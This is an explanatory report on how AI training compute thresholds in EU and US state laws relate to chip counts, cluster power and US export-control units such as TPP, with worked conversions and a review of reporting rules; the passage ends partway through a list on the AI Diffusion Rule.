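# Linking AI training compute rules to chips, data centers and hardware controls

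## Training compute rules and the hardware behind them

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Lawmakers in the European Union and several US states use training compute thresholds to decide which models fall under their strictest AI rules, which place extra duties on the models' developers. The operations run on physical chips in large data centers with heavy power connections, so someone other than the developer could, in principle, use the hardware to estimate, check or cap the total. Governments already regulate that hardware, chiefly through export controls on advanced chips, but the chip rules use a different unit from the model rules and apply to different companies.

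### Operations, chips and clusters

A trained AI model consists largely of a long list of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these weights repeatedly as the model works through its data. Most of the work is multiplying and adding numbers with a fractional part, and these calculations are called floating-point operations, or FLOP. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) write in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that the total number of operations needed to train a model depends on its architecture, the number of weights, the amount of data, how many times the developer reuses that data, and the training algorithm.

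FLOP measures an amount of computation, while a chip's performance is a speed, measured in operations per second (FLOP/s), much as kilometres measure distance and kilometres per hour measure speed. Multiplying a chip's speed by its running time gives the number of operations it performs. A single chip running at 10^15 FLOP/s, which is on the order of a modern AI chip's speed, would need 10^11 seconds, or almost 3,200 years, to perform 10^26 operations. Ten thousand such chips working together at full speed would need about 116 days. Real training runs take longer because they reach only part of the full speed, a fraction called utilization.

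People easily confuse FLOP, a number of operations, with FLOP/s, the number performed per second. The abbreviation FLOPS can stand for either, and researchers sometimes state an amount of compute in petaflop/s-days, which looks like a speed. One petaflop/s-day is the number of operations a machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs in a day, or roughly 10^20.

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic that AI models require, mostly for use in data centers. Nvidia's H100 is the usual example. Many AI chips descend from graphics processing units (GPUs), which researchers adopted for AI training around 2010 to 2012. A cluster is many AI chips connected by a fast network so they can work on one job. Sastry and colleagues use the word for any amount of compute that works as a single system, even if its parts are in different places. In practice, operators keep the chips close together because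 communication over distance is less efficient. The data center is the building that houses the cluster, with its power supply and cooling. Amazon's cloud business had announced a cluster of 20,000 H100s by early 2024. An eight-chip H100 server draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster's servers would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage or cooling.

### The thresholds in law

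The EU has the lowest of the main thresholds. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose AI model counts as one "with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes once cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. The 2026 amendments did not change this number, which still appears in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 51* page. In March 2025 the Commission estimated that a training run of that size costs tens of millions. The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, and it must amend the threshold when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make that necessary. *EU AI Act*, a compliance summary, lists four duties that apply only to models with systemic risk, in addition to the documentation and copyright duties that apply to all general-purpose models.

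California set its threshold ten times higher. SB 53, enacted in September 2025, defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model (broadly trained and adaptable to many tasks) trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text, and three details of its wording matter for connecting the threshold to hardware.

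The count includes the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A company therefore cannot restart the count by building on its own older model, and the total may span many months and more than one cluster. The count also includes integer arithmetic, which the European wording does not mention, so a developer that did much of its training in integer formats could reach different totals under the two laws. A person becomes a "frontier developer" when they start training such a model, if they intend to use that much compute. No total exists at that point, so an inspector could examine only the developer's plan and the chips it has reserved.

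New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education) uses almost exactly the same definition (New York State Senate, *Section 1420*, 2026), but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Under the version the legislature first passed, a model had to exceed 10^26 operations and also cost more than $100 million in compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the final amendment on 27 March 2026. The final law has no cost test, and both states instead add a second tier for "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

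Illinois has followed with SB 315. The bill text from the Illinois General Assembly repeats the 10^26 definition. Law firms disagree about when the law takes effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 1 January 2027, while Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) gives 1 January 2028. The most likely explanation is that the later date applies only to the law's audit requirement, as described in Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 news report comparing the three states, also gives a 2027 start for Illinois.

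| Law | Training threshold | Status, December 2026 | Main duties above the threshold | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 floating-point operations | In force | Evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, ensure cybersecurity | European Commission; *EU AI Act* |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | In force since January 2026 | Publish a transparency report at release; report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Large developers also publish and follow a safety framework | AGORA; The Paypers |
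| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Starts 1 January 2027 | As in California, but with 72 hours to report incidents. Large developers also register with the state | New York State Senate |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Starts 1 January 2027 | Similar to California. Large developers also pay for a yearly independent audit from 2028 | Greenberg Traurig; The Paypers |

Other jurisdictions may have their own thresholds. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) describes the three US state laws together as a de facto national standard for safety and incident reporting.

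### Four properties of compute

Compute would be a poor handle on AI if developers could build leading models without much of it. Sastry and colleagues, a group of nineteen from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, answer with the historical record. Over thirteen years the compute behind notable AI systems doubled about every six months and grew by a factor of 350 million. GPUs gave more computation per dollar over the same period, but that figure doubled only every two to two and a half years. Most of the rest came from spending: developers bought more chips and built bigger clusters. They did so because performance on the training objective improved smoothly and predictably with scale, a pattern that researchers call scaling laws. (Whether training compute remains a good guide to a model's risk is a separate dispute.)

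The group also argues that regulating only the use of finished models would come too late. A single copy of a model runs on relatively few chips, and thieves can copy the weights, so nobody could find every deployment. Training, however, requires thousands of chips at once. The group argues that a regulator could act at this stage because compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and has a concentrated supply chain.

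Detectability is the most intuitive of these. Large clusters sit in buildings up to several football fields in size, which can cost billions of dollars and need permits and an allocation of power. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that the world had only about 140 data centers above 100 megawatts in 2023. A determined government could hide one underground or inside another industrial site, at extra cost, and training spread over many smaller sites would be harder to spot. The larger weakness is that most big data centers house general-purpose computers, and a satellite image of one that does hold AI chips cannot show which model, if any, is being trained there.

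A resource is excludable if its holder can keep others from using it. Whoever possesses a chip can cut off its network connection or power, and two users cannot have the same second of computing time. Algorithms are harder to control because anyone can copy one after publication. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Most AI developers rent their chips from cloud companies, so those companies hold the power to exclude, and a regulator can use that power only if the companies know who their customers are. Cutting off a developer's access to chips after training also does not recover the model's weights.

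The 2024 paper's summary describes compute as easy to measure, report and verify, but a footnote concedes that methods for measuring how much compute a particular model took are not yet fully standardized. Anyone with access to a cluster can count its chips and look up their speed, memory and bandwidth, but this only measures how much computing the cluster could do. Much of the world's AI hardware spends its time running finished models for users (inference) rather than training new ones. Google put inference at 60 percent of the energy it used for machine learning from 2019 to 2021, and Amazon's estimate for its own workload was 90 percent. Those figures are old and the share will have changed, but a cluster's capacity is still only an upper limit on the training it can have done, and the true amount may be far lower.

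The AI chip supply chain is unusually concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Nvidia's share of the design market for data center GPUs was above 90 percent when Sastry and colleagues wrote. A rule that binds three or four firms can therefore reach nearly every new chip. However, only governments with power over those firms have this leverage, and it doesn't extend to chips already sold, which are spread among many more owners. Using it heavily also gives excluded countries a reason to build their own suppliers.

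Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on all four criteria, ahead of data, algorithms and talent. They rate finished models "low" on both detectability and quantifiability. These ratings are their own judgement, but the contrast between compute and models explains why a regulator would turn to hardware. It also creates a problem, because the laws in the table apply to models, and a finished model carries no visible trace of how much compute was used to train it.

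### Where model rules and chip rules part

For now, developers measure their own training compute. The transparency reports that California and New York require must give the developer's website, a contact method, and the model's release date, languages, output formats, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments. New York's registration statement, set out in the amending bill from the New York State Senate, covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contact persons. Neither the reports nor the statement must include a compute figure, although the New York office in charge may add reporting requirements by regulation. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide, advises companies to write a memorandum that includes their "computing assumptions". A company that concludes from its own memorandum that it stayed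 under 10^26 need do nothing more. In the EU, the provider also supplies the technical documentation, which it gives to the authorities on request.

Illinois goes furthest towards outside checks. From 2028, an independent auditor must report each year on a large frontier developer's internal controls and whether it substantially complies with the law. By contrast, Akerman, another law firm, finds no clear mechanism yet in California or New York for verifying that developers follow their own safety frameworks. California's legislators considered requiring audits from 2030 but dropped them to meet opposition, according to a California State Assembly bill analysis. The Illinois audit applies only to companies that already count as large frontier developers, so a company that undercounts its operations and places itself below the threshold would not have to hire the auditor who might catch the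 error.

The California Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the state's definition of a frontier model. One criterion is whether parties other than the developer can verify who falls under the definition. The department invited public comments until June 2026, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, and its first recommendations are due on 1 January 2027.

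Unlike training compute rules, US export controls apply to the sale and shipment of chips. They rate a chip mainly by its speed, in a unit called total processing performance (TPP). They also depend on who is buying the chip and where it will go, but not on what the buyer will train. A lawfully exported chip could be used only to answer customers' questions, or it could help train a model that takes 10^26 operations, and the export records would be the same. A developer can also exceed 10^26 operations on rented chips, without buying or shipping any.

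### Three senses of alignment

Legislators could link the two kinds of rule by defining both in terms of the same quantity. If they wanted the chip rule to cover every cluster able to train a 10^26 model, they would have to choose a training period, because the model threshold is an amount of computation and a cluster's rating is a speed. Using the round-number chip from above, running at full speed, a limit of 116 days would cover clusters of 10,000 chips or more, while a limit of one year would cover clusters of about 3,200 or more. No technical fact determines the period, and the choice affects how many companies the rule covers.

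Another way is to check both rules against the same evidence. A developer might say that its model took less than 10^26 operations to train, while the data center's owner has records of how many chips the developer used and for how long. If the records show ten thousand of these chips for 100 days, the chips could have performed at most about 8.6 × 10^25 operations, so any training on that cluster stayed below the developer's figure. If they show 300 days, the maximum rises to 2.6 × 10^26, and the records alone can't confirm or refute the claim, since the developer may have used much of that time for inference or for other models. One cluster's records also can't rule out training on a second cluster elsewhere. This partial check doesn't require the two rules to have matching definitions, and an auditor could make it even under a statute that sets no threshold for chips.

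The rules can also share a point of enforcement, meaning the person or device that can stop a violation. At present, they are enforced at very different points. The state model laws penalize developers after a violation. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the penalties at up to $1 million per violation in California, and in New York at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of what New York's original version allowed. Export controls stop an exporter before the chip leaves. A joined rule might require a data center operator to refuse a training job from a developer that has not met its duties, or it might rely on a function in the chip itself. Here, too, the rules can align in one way without aligning in the others. For example, a government could order a cloud company to cut off a named customer without anyone having to count computing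 operations.

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies with a large computing cluster to tell the US government where the cluster was and how much total computing power it had. A regulator could have checked a developer's training figures against this information, but the reporting duty alone did not give anyone the means to halt a training run.

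## Converting a training threshold into chips, time and power

The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contains the multiplication that connects a cluster's speed with a model's training compute:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilization × time

The number of chips a developer would need to reach a legal threshold is the threshold divided by the product of chip speed in FLOP/s, utilization and time in seconds.

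Suppose a developer trains a model on Nvidia H100s for 90 days. Each chip has a peak speed of about 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. If the developer achieves 40 percent of that peak, one chip does about 3.96 × 10^14 useful operations per second. Over 90 days (7,776,000 seconds), that comes to about 3.08 × 10^21 operations per chip. The developer would then need about 32,500 chips to reach the 10^26 threshold of the US state laws, or about 3,250 to reach the EU's 10^25 threshold.

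At this speed and utilization, 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours and 10^25 about 7 million, whether the developer uses many chips briefly or fewer chips for longer.

The power a run needs can be estimated from its chip count. An eight-chip H100 server draws 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip. The chip itself accounts for at most 700 watts of that, and the rest goes to the server's ordinary processors, memory, network cards and fans. The servers for the 10^26 run would therefore draw about 41 megawatts, and those for the 10^25 run about 4. Cooling, network switches and electrical losses add to this. Assuming they add a quarter, though sites vary a lot, the totals are about 52 and 5 megawatts. A 52-megawatt site is large, while a 5-megawatt site would not stand out, so power draw is a much better clue to a run near the American thresholds than to one near the European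 threshold.

### Where the inputs come from

The number of chips is the easiest input for an outsider to learn, because both the developer and the data center's owner know it. It often changes during a run, as chips fail or are added. The European Commission tells providers (its term for companies that put a model on the market) to apply the formula separately to each period with a constant number of chips and add the results. For example, 20,000 H100s for 30 days followed by 38,750 for 60 days would give the same total as 32,500 for all 90 days.

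Peak speed comes from the manufacturer's data sheet, but it is easy to pick the wrong figure. Nvidia's H100 data sheet lists 1,979 trillion operations per second for 16-bit arithmetic, with a footnote that this assumes "sparsity", a technique in which the chip skips half of the multiplications because one of the numbers is zero. Developers rarely train this way, so the right figure is half that, 989 trillion, which the Commission also uses. The H100 also comes in slower versions, so someone who knows only that a cluster contains "H100s" could overstate its speed. For a cluster with several types of chip, the Commission asks for an average weighted by the number of each.

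The number of chips a developer needs depends heavily on which chip it uses. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give 312 trillion operations per second for the A100, the chip Nvidia sold before the H100, and calculate that one A100 running at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At 40 percent utilization, a developer would need about 103,000 A100s to reach 10^26 operations in 90 days, more than three times the number of H100s it would need.

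The figure for training time comes from the developer's logs or the cloud company's bills, which may differ because a customer can rent chips for weeks before training starts.

Utilization, the share of the chips' peak speed that a training run achieves, is the hardest input to establish. Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, for other chips to finish their share of the work, or for engineers to restart the run after a failure. Nvidia's monitoring software reports "GPU utilization", but this measures only how often the chip was doing anything. It can read close to 100 percent while the chip performs arithmetic at a third of its peak speed. To calculate true utilization, a developer multiplies the operations the model needs for each token (a word or part of a word) by the tokens the cluster processes per second, then divides by the cluster's combined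 peak speed. The company renting out the chips usually doesn't know the model's size or how many tokens it processes.

Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,000 H100s and reported utilization of 38 to 43 percent, so 40 percent is realistic for 16-bit training on a large cluster. The Commission assumes 50 percent in its examples and doesn't explain the choice.

The right percentage also depends on whether the developer counts time when the run is stopped. If a run achieves 40 percent while running but is stopped for a tenth of the 90 days, it averages 36 percent over the whole period. The developer would then need about 36,100 chips to reach 10^26.

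### Counting operations from the model

A developer can also leave the hardware out and count from the model's design, as the number of training passes times the operations in each pass. For a dense transformer, the Commission gives a simple approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A transformer is the standard design for language models. "Dense" means that every token passes through all of the model's parameters, which are essentially its weights. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token in training. The forward pass, in which the model makes a prediction, uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations.

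At six operations per parameter for each token, training a dense model with 500 billion parameters on 33.3 trillion tokens would take about 10^26 operations. To finish in 90 days, the 32,500 H100s from the example would have to process about 4.3 million tokens per second. That is about 1.3 × 10^19 useful operations per second, or 40 percent of the chips' combined peak.

The Commission calculates training compute for several small, unnamed models in its annex. One has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10^22 operations. Another has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which gives a higher total of 1.3 × 10^23. A token counts each time the model is trained on it, so the Commission uses a figure of about 10 trillion for a model that went through 61 billion tokens 164 times.

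The two methods can be checked against each other for Llama 3.1 405B, because Meta published the inputs for both. The model's 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens imply 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Meta also reported about 30.8 million H100-hours, in which the chips could have done 1.1 × 10^26 operations at full speed. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a utilization of about 35 percent, a little below the range Meta reported. The difference may come from hours spent on interruptions and later stages of training.

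The approximation fails for some common designs. In a "mixture-of-experts" model, each token passes through only some of the parameters, so the developer has to put only that number into the formula. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses 50 billion for each token, counting all of them would overstate its training compute by a factor of twenty.

Very long inputs cause an error in the other direction, because the formula leaves out the work the model does comparing the tokens in an input with one another. The Commission's footnote says the approximation holds if the number of parameters is well above one twelfth of the number of tokens in the input. This looks like a mistake, because the 2020 paper on scaling laws that the Commission cites, by Kaplan and colleagues, uses the width of the model's layers, which is far smaller than its parameter count. For an input of a million tokens,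 one twelfth is about 83,000, and every large language model has more parameters than that, so the footnote as written would never rule the formula out.

The two methods are also not fully independent. Developers normally derive utilization from the model count, so if they put that percentage into the hardware formula, they get the model count back. The hardware method is a separate check only when someone other than the developer supplies the number of chips and the hours.

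### What the European Commission asks providers to do

Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024 that there was no standard way to measure training compute. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 partly provided one for the EU. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026.

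A provider should make its first estimate before the large pre-training run starts, since it has to plan the run and reserve chips by then. If the estimate is above 10^25, the provider must notify the Commission without delay and within two weeks. The notification should state the compute to two significant figures and describe how the provider estimated it. If the estimate is lower, the provider should keep tracking the model's compute during training and for the rest of the model's life, in case later work takes the total over the threshold.

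Before training, the hardware method uses the reserved chips, scheduled time and expected utilization, while the model count uses the intended model size and number of tokens. Providers may use either method, or any other, if they document their assumptions and believe the result is accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure.

Under that margin of acceptable error, a provider could estimate 8 × 10^24 when the true total is 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. Any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 is compatible with a true total on either side of the threshold. In the 90-day example, this range corresponds to about 2,500 to 4,600 H100s. A regulator who finds 2,800 chips where the provider's estimate implied 2,500 has not shown that the provider broke any rule.

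Deciding which operations belong in the total is harder. The Commission's general rule is that providers should include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This covers pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data, unless that data is publicly accessible. If a provider generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the compute used for all 100 counts. If it builds a model by merging the weights of several others, the compute that trained those models counts too.

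Several other uses of chips need not count, even though they can take a lot of compute:

- tests of the finished model, including attempts to provoke harmful behavior
- exploratory research and failed experiments, where only the researchers' knowledge carries over
- training a larger "parent" model that the provider then uses to teach a smaller one, a technique called distillation
- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning
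- repeating calculations to save memory

The last item matters to anyone who measures operations on the chips themselves. During training, a chip can store the intermediate results of the forward pass, or discard them and recalculate them when the backward pass needs them. Repeating the whole forward pass adds two operations to the usual six, so a counter on the chip could record up to a third more operations than the provider has to report.

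Chip records can therefore overstate or understate the legal total. A developer may use its training cluster for tests and failed experiments that don't count towards that total. It may also generate private training data on an inference cluster in another building. Those operations count, but they never appear in the training cluster's records. Distillation creates the largest gap, because a small model can gain much of its ability from a parent model that took far more compute to train, and the parent's training doesn't count towards the small model's total.

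Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute. They argue that the evidence linking compute to performance concerns pre-training, that fine-tuning adds little compute, and that downstream companies fine-tune the same model too often for repeated measurement to be practical. By their estimate, fine-tuning usually takes about 1 percent as much compute as pre-training, and it took 14 percent in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. Developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning, which weakens the claim that later training adds little. Heim and Koessler also report that improvements made after pre-training can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. This supports the Commission's decision to look beyond pre-training, although counting operations is a poor way to measure such gains when they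 require little compute.

### How far the answer moves

The table below changes one input of the H100 example at a time. The power column covers the servers only.

| Change | Chips for 10^26 | Chips for 10^25 | Server power for 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (16-bit, 40% utilization, 90 days) | 32,500 | 3,250 | 41 MW |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 16,250 | 1,625 | 21 MW |
| 30% utilization | 43,300 | 4,330 | 55 MW |
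| 50% utilization | 26,000 | 2,600 | 33 MW |
| 30 days | 97,500 | 9,750 | 124 MW |
| 180 days | 16,250 | 1,625 | 21 MW |
| 365 days | 8,000 | 800 | 10 MW |

Utilization has the smallest effect. If someone assumes 40 percent and the true figure is between 30 and 50, the estimate is off by at most a quarter, which is within the Commission's 30 percent margin. An outsider with good records of chips and hours could therefore make a usable estimate of a cluster's training compute, provided the cluster spent all of those hours training one model in a known number format.

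Changing the number format has a larger effect. The H100 does 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit, because shorter numbers take less circuitry and memory. The Commission counts operations the same way at any precision, so a developer that switches to 8-bit could reach the threshold with about half the chips. The gain is usually smaller in practice, because developers keep some calculations in longer formats and the network between the chips doesn't speed up. If utilization fell from 40 to 30 percent after the switch, the 10^26 run would take about 21,700 chips. An outsider can't tell which format a developer used from the chip count or the bill.

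Duration can vary the most. A developer that trained for a year could reach 10^26 with about 8,000 H100s and 10 megawatts of server power, a quarter of what the 90-day run requires. The compute used to train leading models is growing so quickly that a developer that spends a year on one run may fall behind its competitors. This gives companies a commercial reason to train faster, but it would not stop one that cared more about avoiding attention than about keeping up.

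Uncertainty about number format, utilization and training time compounds. Performing 10^26 operations takes about 6,500 H100s with 8-bit arithmetic, 50 percent utilization and 180 days. With 16-bit arithmetic, 30 percent utilization and 30 days, it takes about 130,000, or twenty times as many. A chip count for 10^26 operations is therefore meaningless without all three inputs.

### From export-control units back to operations

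Total processing performance (TPP), the export-control unit, combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on. Pillsbury, a law firm, locates the definition in a technical note to the control-list entry for advanced chips. The formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Data sheets count the multiplication and the addition separately, which is why the formula has a 2. TPP is therefore the data-sheet speed in trillions of operations per second, without sparsity, times the bit length. If a chip supports several formats, its rating is the highest result among them.

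For the H100, 989 × 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800. The 8-bit calculation, 1,979 × 8, gives the same result because the speed doubles while the bit length halves. A developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit can therefore double the operations that count towards the EU threshold without changing the cluster's TPP. This means the conversion between TPP and training compute depends on the number format.

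Dividing TPP by the bit length and multiplying by 10^12 converts it back into FLOP/s. In January 2026, according to Pillsbury, the US government began to consider exports to China case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000. A chip at that limit would run at about 1.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. About 24,500 of these chips would reach 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 40 percent utilization.

A facility's aggregate TPP is the sum of its chips' TPP ratings. Exporters already calculate this sum for US license applications, under regulations that the website CustomsMobile reproduces. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a new US rule that requires exporters to get a license for chips if they know a data center will use them to give companies from China and certain other countries access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP.

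Dividing that limit by 16 gives 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s, the peak speed of about 758 H100s. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) cites a similar figure from TechCrunch, about 750. The servers for these chips would draw just under one megawatt. At 40 percent utilization, the chips would perform about 2.3 × 10^24 operations in 90 days, less than a quarter of the EU threshold of 10^25. They would need about 386 days to reach that threshold and more than ten years to reach 10^26.

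With 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilization, the cluster would reach 10^25 operations in about 193 days. An inspector would have to allow for 8-bit arithmetic at full speed, and so could be certain that the cluster had not reached 10^25 only during the first 77 days.

The same calculation can convert a training threshold into a cluster size, which is what a lawmaker would need. A cluster that can just reach 10^25 operations in 90 days, using 16-bit arithmetic at 40 percent utilization, has an aggregate TPP of about 51 million. Over a year, the figure falls to about 12.7 million, close to the limit in the US rule. This match may well be a coincidence, and it disappears with 8-bit arithmetic.

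The US limit of 12,000,000 TPP does not cap training compute. The European and Californian totals keep growing as a developer trains its model further, and neither resets after 90 days or a year. A customer that stayed just under the US limit could therefore pass any training threshold by training for long enough. To cap training compute by capping speed, a government would also have to limit how long a developer may use the chips on one model.

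## Setting the legal threshold for chips and clusters

A lawmaker who wants to pair a training threshold with a hardware rule has to decide what the rule will count. Since 2022, US officials have tried limiting the speed of a single chip, the speed of a cluster, the chips one buyer receives in a year and the chips a country holds in total. Limits on a cluster, a buyer or a country can be converted into an amount of training compute by assuming how many days the chips run, but a limit on a single chip can't, because the buyer decides how many chips to use.

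Unless stated otherwise, the conversions below assume 16-bit arithmetic at 40 percent utilization, as in the earlier H100 example.

### The single chip

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes the US export rules, first restricted sales of AI chips to China in October 2022. It did so because it had determined that military and intelligence services in certain countries could use even small quantities of advanced chips, according to its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). This concern had little to do with large training runs. A per-chip limit suits that concern because an exporter can tell from the data sheet whether a chip is over the limit, without knowing how many the buyer already owns.

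The strictest category covers any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. Nvidia's A100 is just above this threshold, at about 5,000, and the H100 is far above it, at about 15,800. The category also covers chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if their "performance density" is at least 5.92.

Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. It stops a manufacturer from avoiding the limit by splitting a fast chip into smaller ones. The H100's density is about 19. If Nvidia split the design into quarters, each would have a TPP of about 4,000 but would still need a license because its density would be the same. Splitting it into ten would avoid the license requirement, since each piece would have a TPP just under 1,600, but the buyer would have ten times as many chips to connect.

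A second category covers somewhat slower or less dense chips and applies to a shorter list of countries that includes China. Nvidia designed its H20 chip to stay below both categories. The H20 has a TPP of about 2,370 and a density of about 2.9. Nvidia could sell it to China without a license until April 2025, when the government told the company it needed one.

A developer with enough H20s could still have reached any training threshold. The chip's 16-bit speed is about 1.48 × 10^14 FLOP/s, so 10^26 operations in 90 days would take about 217,000 of them, compared with 32,500 H100s. The developer would have to pay for many more servers and network links, and utilization would probably fall. A per-chip limit therefore raises the cost of a large run but doesn't cap its size. The limits alone don't establish the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2025 assertion that nobody could train a model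 on more than 10^26 operations without advanced chips of the kind it controls, though the assertion may fairly describe what companies could manage in practice.

The per-chip limit also covers hardware that isn't made for large-scale training. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, has a TPP of about 5,300. BIS made an exception for chips not designed or marketed for data centers. Exporters can send these chips to China after notifying the government at least 25 days ahead.

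### The cluster

Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, was the first US measure to set one threshold for models and another for clusters. A developer had to report a model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data. The owner of a cluster had to report it if the machines were in one data center, had network connections faster than 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second. The Commerce Department could replace these interim figures.

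At 40 percent utilization, such a cluster performs 4 × 10^19 useful operations per second, so it would take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, to perform 10^26 operations. A developer would need about 101,000 H100s to build it, and the servers would draw about 129 megawatts.

The order did not explain why it paired these two thresholds. A cluster at the reporting threshold could complete a 10^26-operation run in about a month, which is short for a run of this size, so the cluster threshold was high compared with the model threshold. A cluster of 32,500 H100s can reach 10^26 operations in 90 days, but it has only a third of the speed that would have required its owner to report. To cover every cluster capable of a 90-day run, the threshold would have had to be about 3.2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The higher threshold is still defensible because the developer of a 10^26 model had to report anyway.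 The cluster duty was a second source of information about the largest sites, and a high threshold meant that small data center owners did not have to report.

The network condition was meant to exclude buildings full of poorly connected machines, which a limit on total speed alone would have caught. Together, these machines can have the same total speed as a training cluster, but they can't exchange results fast enough to train one large model.

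The order was less clear about number formats and did not specify which one to use when measuring a cluster's speed. In 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI built a cluster of 100,000 H100s. Their combined speed is 9.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, just below the threshold, but about twice that in 8-bit arithmetic, well above it.

In September 2024, BIS proposed a permanent reporting rule. The Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) kept the 10^26 and 10^20 figures. BIS specified that the cluster's speed should be measured without sparsity, a technique that doubles the speed listed on a chip's data sheet, but did not specify the number format. It also raised the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second. Nvidia's H100 servers usually have a 400-gigabit link for each chip and its A100 servers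 a 200-gigabit link, so if the threshold refers to a single link, the change would have excluded most A100 clusters.

Companies would have reported every quarter on what they had done and what they planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent follow-up questions, which companies would have had 30 days to answer. A company that fell below the thresholds would have had to keep filing until it had submitted seven quarterly reports without changes. BIS relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government collect information about the industries that supply national defense. It had already used that law in January 2024 for a mandatory survey of companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop large models.

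Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* points out that the proposal applied to both developers and the cloud companies that supply them. For the very largest runs, the government could have compared reports from two parties about the same hardware. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, before BIS had finished the rule.

California's legislature passed a similar pairing in SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill copied the 10^20 and 100-gigabit figures but did not require the machines to be in one data center. It also went beyond reporting. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model (one that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million), the cluster's operator would have had to identify the customer, assess whether it intended to train one, and be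 able to shut the job down.

The mismatch between the two numbers would have mattered more in this bill than in the executive order, because the cluster threshold determined which operators would have to question their customers. An operator whose cluster ran at 9 × 10^19 FLOP/s would have had no duties, even though its customer could reach 10^26 operations in 32 days. SB 53 later kept the 10^26 figure but dropped the duties on cluster operators.

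### The buyer and the country

In January 2025, days before the Biden administration ended, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited exports of both AI models and chips. The rule required a license to export the weights of any closed model (one whose developer has not published the weights) trained with 10^26 operations or more. It also required a license to export chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions that depended on the destination and the quantity.

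Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025) describes three groups of countries. Nineteen low-risk destinations, counting the United States itself, could get chips more or less freely, while 25 embargoed ones, including China, could get almost none. The quantity limits applied to every other country, and they worked at three levels:

- A single buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year without a license.
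- Beyond that, exporters needed a license. BIS would normally approve applications until the country had received 790 million TPP over the years 2025 to 2027, and then refuse them. It could double the figure for countries whose governments gave security assurances.
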